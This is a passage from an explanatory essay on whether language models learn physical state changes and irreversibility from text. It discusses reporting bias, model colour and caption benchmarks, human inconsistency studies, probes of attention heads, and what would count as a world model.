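An egg that goes from raw to cooked to burnt is a machine of this kind, with three states and no way to return to an earlier one. The same experiment could therefore test irreversibility by using hidden machines, some with dead ends and some without, and asking the model which moves it could undo. As with the invented paste dorrin, no training text would contain the answer.

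### What text gives away

Writers seldom state obvious facts, but they often rely on them. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which makes sense only if dropped glasses usually do break. Similarly, "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and sentences such as "it was too late to save the sauce" and "she glued the vase, but you could still see the cracks" imply that some damage is permanent. Recipes contain clues too, because cooks whisk raw eggs and slice boiled ones. A model predicting the next word in thousands of recipes will do better if it distinguishes raw eggs from boiled ones.

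Text even has an advantage over experience here. A film of an egg frying shows what happened to that egg, but no film can show that frying can't be undone. A writer can say so directly, as teachers do when they tell children that nobody can uncook an egg.

Larger models trained on the same kind of data have also overcome some reporting bias. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", because writers tend to mention a colour when it is unusual. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that small language models exaggerated this bias, by about 5% on average for objects with one typical colour.

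Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, then tested larger models. These are the results for 198 objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots. The prompts for GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model, began with five worked examples.

| How the answer was chosen | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent colour in Google's books | – | 43.9% |
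| RoBERTa | 335 million | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | About 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version | About 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest version | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest version | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Across the 521 objects tested, larger versions of PaLM agreed more with people and slightly less with the word counts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned the typical colour from longer passages that do state it. Even then, the models would have learned it from text.

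The banana result shows that a bias in the text need not produce an equal bias in the model. It doesn't show that text can teach irreversibility, because the colour of a banana is a much simpler fact than whether a change is permanent. Similarly, in the simulated home, most of the apparent advantage of experience disappeared once researchers described the situations to text-only models in ordinary sentences.

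### People match patterns too

Studdiford and Lupyan found that people's answers about physical changes, like models' answers, can vary with details that shouldn't matter. Critics often explain such inconsistency in models by saying that models only match patterns, whereas people reason from a model of the world. In the study, when the coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% said that the stew gets colder. People were also twice as likely to think that knocking over an empty teapot had made the table wet as to think that knocking over an empty jar had.

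The stew result may partly reflect a sensible reading of the story. Someone who turns on a stove while a stew is on the table is probably about to heat it, and the only options were "warmer" and "colder". That explanation doesn't work for the teapot, which was empty.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the attention heads that produced the humanlike answers in language models, mainly Gemma 4 12B. They replaced each head's output with its output for a slightly different story. Some heads mattered more when the relation changed, for example from north to south, and others when only the objects changed, for example from a painting to a mountain.

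Switching off the heads that responded to objects made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Switching off those that responded to relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. So Gemma represented the abstract relations, but its answers resembled people's mainly because it was sensitive to the particular objects.

This weakens the argument that inconsistent answers show a limit of learning from text, because people who have used stoves for years are inconsistent too. It doesn't show that people and models reason the same way. Gemma got only 61% of the questions right, and the strongest models avoided many of the human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect the strongest models, and they don't rule out that these models, or people, also have proper world models. A person who gets the stew question wrong can usually see the mistake when someone points it out.

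### Five ways to get an egg wrong

Suppose a model reads that Anna fried an egg and put it in the fridge, and then predicts that she will whisk it in the morning. This error has at least five possible causes, and each needs a different test.

| Explanation | What went wrong | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model has no information that cooked eggs stay cooked | It fails however researchers ask, and probes find nothing, but it succeeds when the story states the rule |
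| Knowledge not used | The model has the information but doesn't apply it | It says that fried eggs can't become raw, or a probe finds the right answer, yet its prediction is still wrong |
| Poor tracking | The model lost the frying among other events | It is right just after the frying and wrong several events later, and a reminder that the egg is fried fixes the error |
| Poor perception | The model misread a picture or film | It is right when it reads an accurate description and wrong when it sees the film |
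| Flawed test | The question or the answer key is at fault | Careful people reject the official answer, or the model fails in only one answer format |

Models often seem to encode knowledge that they don't use. Probes often found the right next state when the model's own judgment was wrong. The largest PaLM model named the right colour for 53% of the single-colour objects without examples and 81% with five, and five examples can hardly have taught it the colours of the rest.

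The checks work best together. Stating the rule can help a model that overlooked it as well as one that never learned it, so an improvement doesn't prove that the knowledge was missing. Probes can also miss information. Poor tracking can look like missing knowledge too. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that earlier information interferes with newer updates far more in language models than in people. A model with this problem might describe the egg as raw because the story began with a raw egg.

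The survey also lists three causes that researchers have proposed for failures of memory and self-control: attention that spreads too widely, training that rewards predicting the next word, and a lack of physical experience. All three apply to the same models, so we can't tell from a low score which of them are responsible.

To show that there is a limit on what models can learn from text, researchers would have to show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge and that the gap remains when it trains on more explicit text. In the Japanese recipe study, training on written lists of ingredient states made the larger models better at judging whether an ingredient was still in its original state. Text could evidently provide the information they had lacked, or failed to use.

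### Whether pictures help

Images and video could help correct reporting bias, because a film shows an egg turning white whether or not anyone mentions it. Some early results supported this. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found that models trained on images as well as text did better on visual facts than text-only models. But both kinds of model gave answers closer to the distribution of colours in Wikipedia than to people's judgments.

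One reason is that these models learn from pictures with captions, and caption writers leave out the obvious too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give the example of a photo of a boy throwing a ball, where hardly anyone would add that the ball will fall. They estimate that only 0.2% of the roughly two billion captions in LAION really describe what comes before or after something, and 0.1% describe what is absent or untrue. A caption saying that an egg is no longer raw would have to do both.

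In one test, models had to decide whether a picture showed the moment before or after an event. In the other, they had to pick the property an object does not have.

| Who answered | Before or after | What the object is not |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, five sizes | 52–59% | 12–13% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 74.5% | 28.4% |
| Molmo, 7B-D | 80.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 22.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.0% | 64.7% |
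| People | 100% | 100% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture, did worse than chance on the second test because it tends to ignore the word "not". More data and larger models did not improve its scores on the first test. Kamath and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't overcome reporting bias. Their conclusion is convincing for CLIP, but o1 had nearly solved the first test by 2024. Since OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, outsiders can't tell whether scale or better data made the difference.

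Kamath and colleagues recommend more explicit text as the remedy. When they gave people the instructions from an ordinary captioning project, 2 of 100 captions described what came before or after, compared with 44 when they asked for this directly. They couldn't afford to train a large model on captions like these, but they ran a small experiment on counting. Extra training on 26,000 ordinary examples raised LLaVA's counting score from 49.8% to 50.7%, while training on the same number of examples with much more counting raised it to 54.4%.

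To isolate the effect of pictures, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether they are given pictures. The comparison on Japanese recipes didn't do this. Models can also answer wrongly when shown the change, as when they were shown water being left behind in a glass and answered "the same".

Models that generate video allow a different test, because they have to draw the egg as raw or cooked whenever it is visible. A researcher could ask for a video in which someone fries an egg, carries it behind a cupboard and comes out on the other side. If the egg is raw when it reappears, the model has failed to keep track of its state. A probe could check whether the model's internal states distinguish a cooked egg from a raw one while the cupboard hides it.

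Schlangen (2022) argues in *Norm Participation Grounds Language* that adding images or video misses what grounds language, because words get their meaning from a community that has public standards for using them and argues about those standards. This is plausible for some questions about irreversibility. Whether the chemists "unboiled" an egg depends partly on what people agree to call unboiling, which footage can't settle. However, whether someone can whisk the result depends on the physical state of the egg.

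### What would count as a world model

Critics and defenders often disagree about whether language models have world models because they set different requirements for a world model. According to Studdiford and Lupyan, critics usually expect it to represent causes and effects, to support inference from effect to cause as well as from cause to effect, and to treat the same relation alike whatever the objects are. Defenders tend to point instead to internal representations of space, colour or the positions in a game. They can also argue that a particular test failed to bring out an ability the model has.

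| Requirement | A test with state changes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal states carry the situation and affect its answers | Edit the states and see whether the answers follow | Partly met in the experiments with beakers and swapped objects |
| The model updates a record as it reads | Look for the new state before anyone asks | Mixed, since models doing the box task mostly found the contents only when asked |
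| The model reasons from effects back to causes | The soup got colder, so was it on the stove or the table? | Mixed, since models do well on some stories and fail on the same story in the other direction |
| Irrelevant details don't matter | Replace the coffee with stew | Often not met, by models or by people |
| The model can discover rules by acting | Find the dead ends in a hidden machine | Partly met for small machines, though nobody has reported a test on dead ends |

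Some of these requirements are open to dispute. A model that always finds the right answer by looking back through the text doesn't need a running record in practice, except on tasks such as the swaps. Consistency across objects is also a demanding standard if adults don't meet it, although a kitchen robot may need to be more consistent than the average adult.

Even a perfect score on a written test of state changes would not satisfy Harnad. Harnad distinguishes a test of conversation alone from one in which a robot must match people in both what it says and what it does, and argues that only the second would show that the robot's words connect to things. Harnad also holds that understanding something feels like something, which even the robot test cannot measure, nor can any other.

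The requirement closest to irreversibility is that the model uses its representation to work out which states are still reachable. Researchers could test this by changing a model's internal record of the egg from cooked to raw halfway through a story, without changing the text. If the model uses that record to plan, it should continue the story with Anna making her mayonnaise with the egg from the pan.
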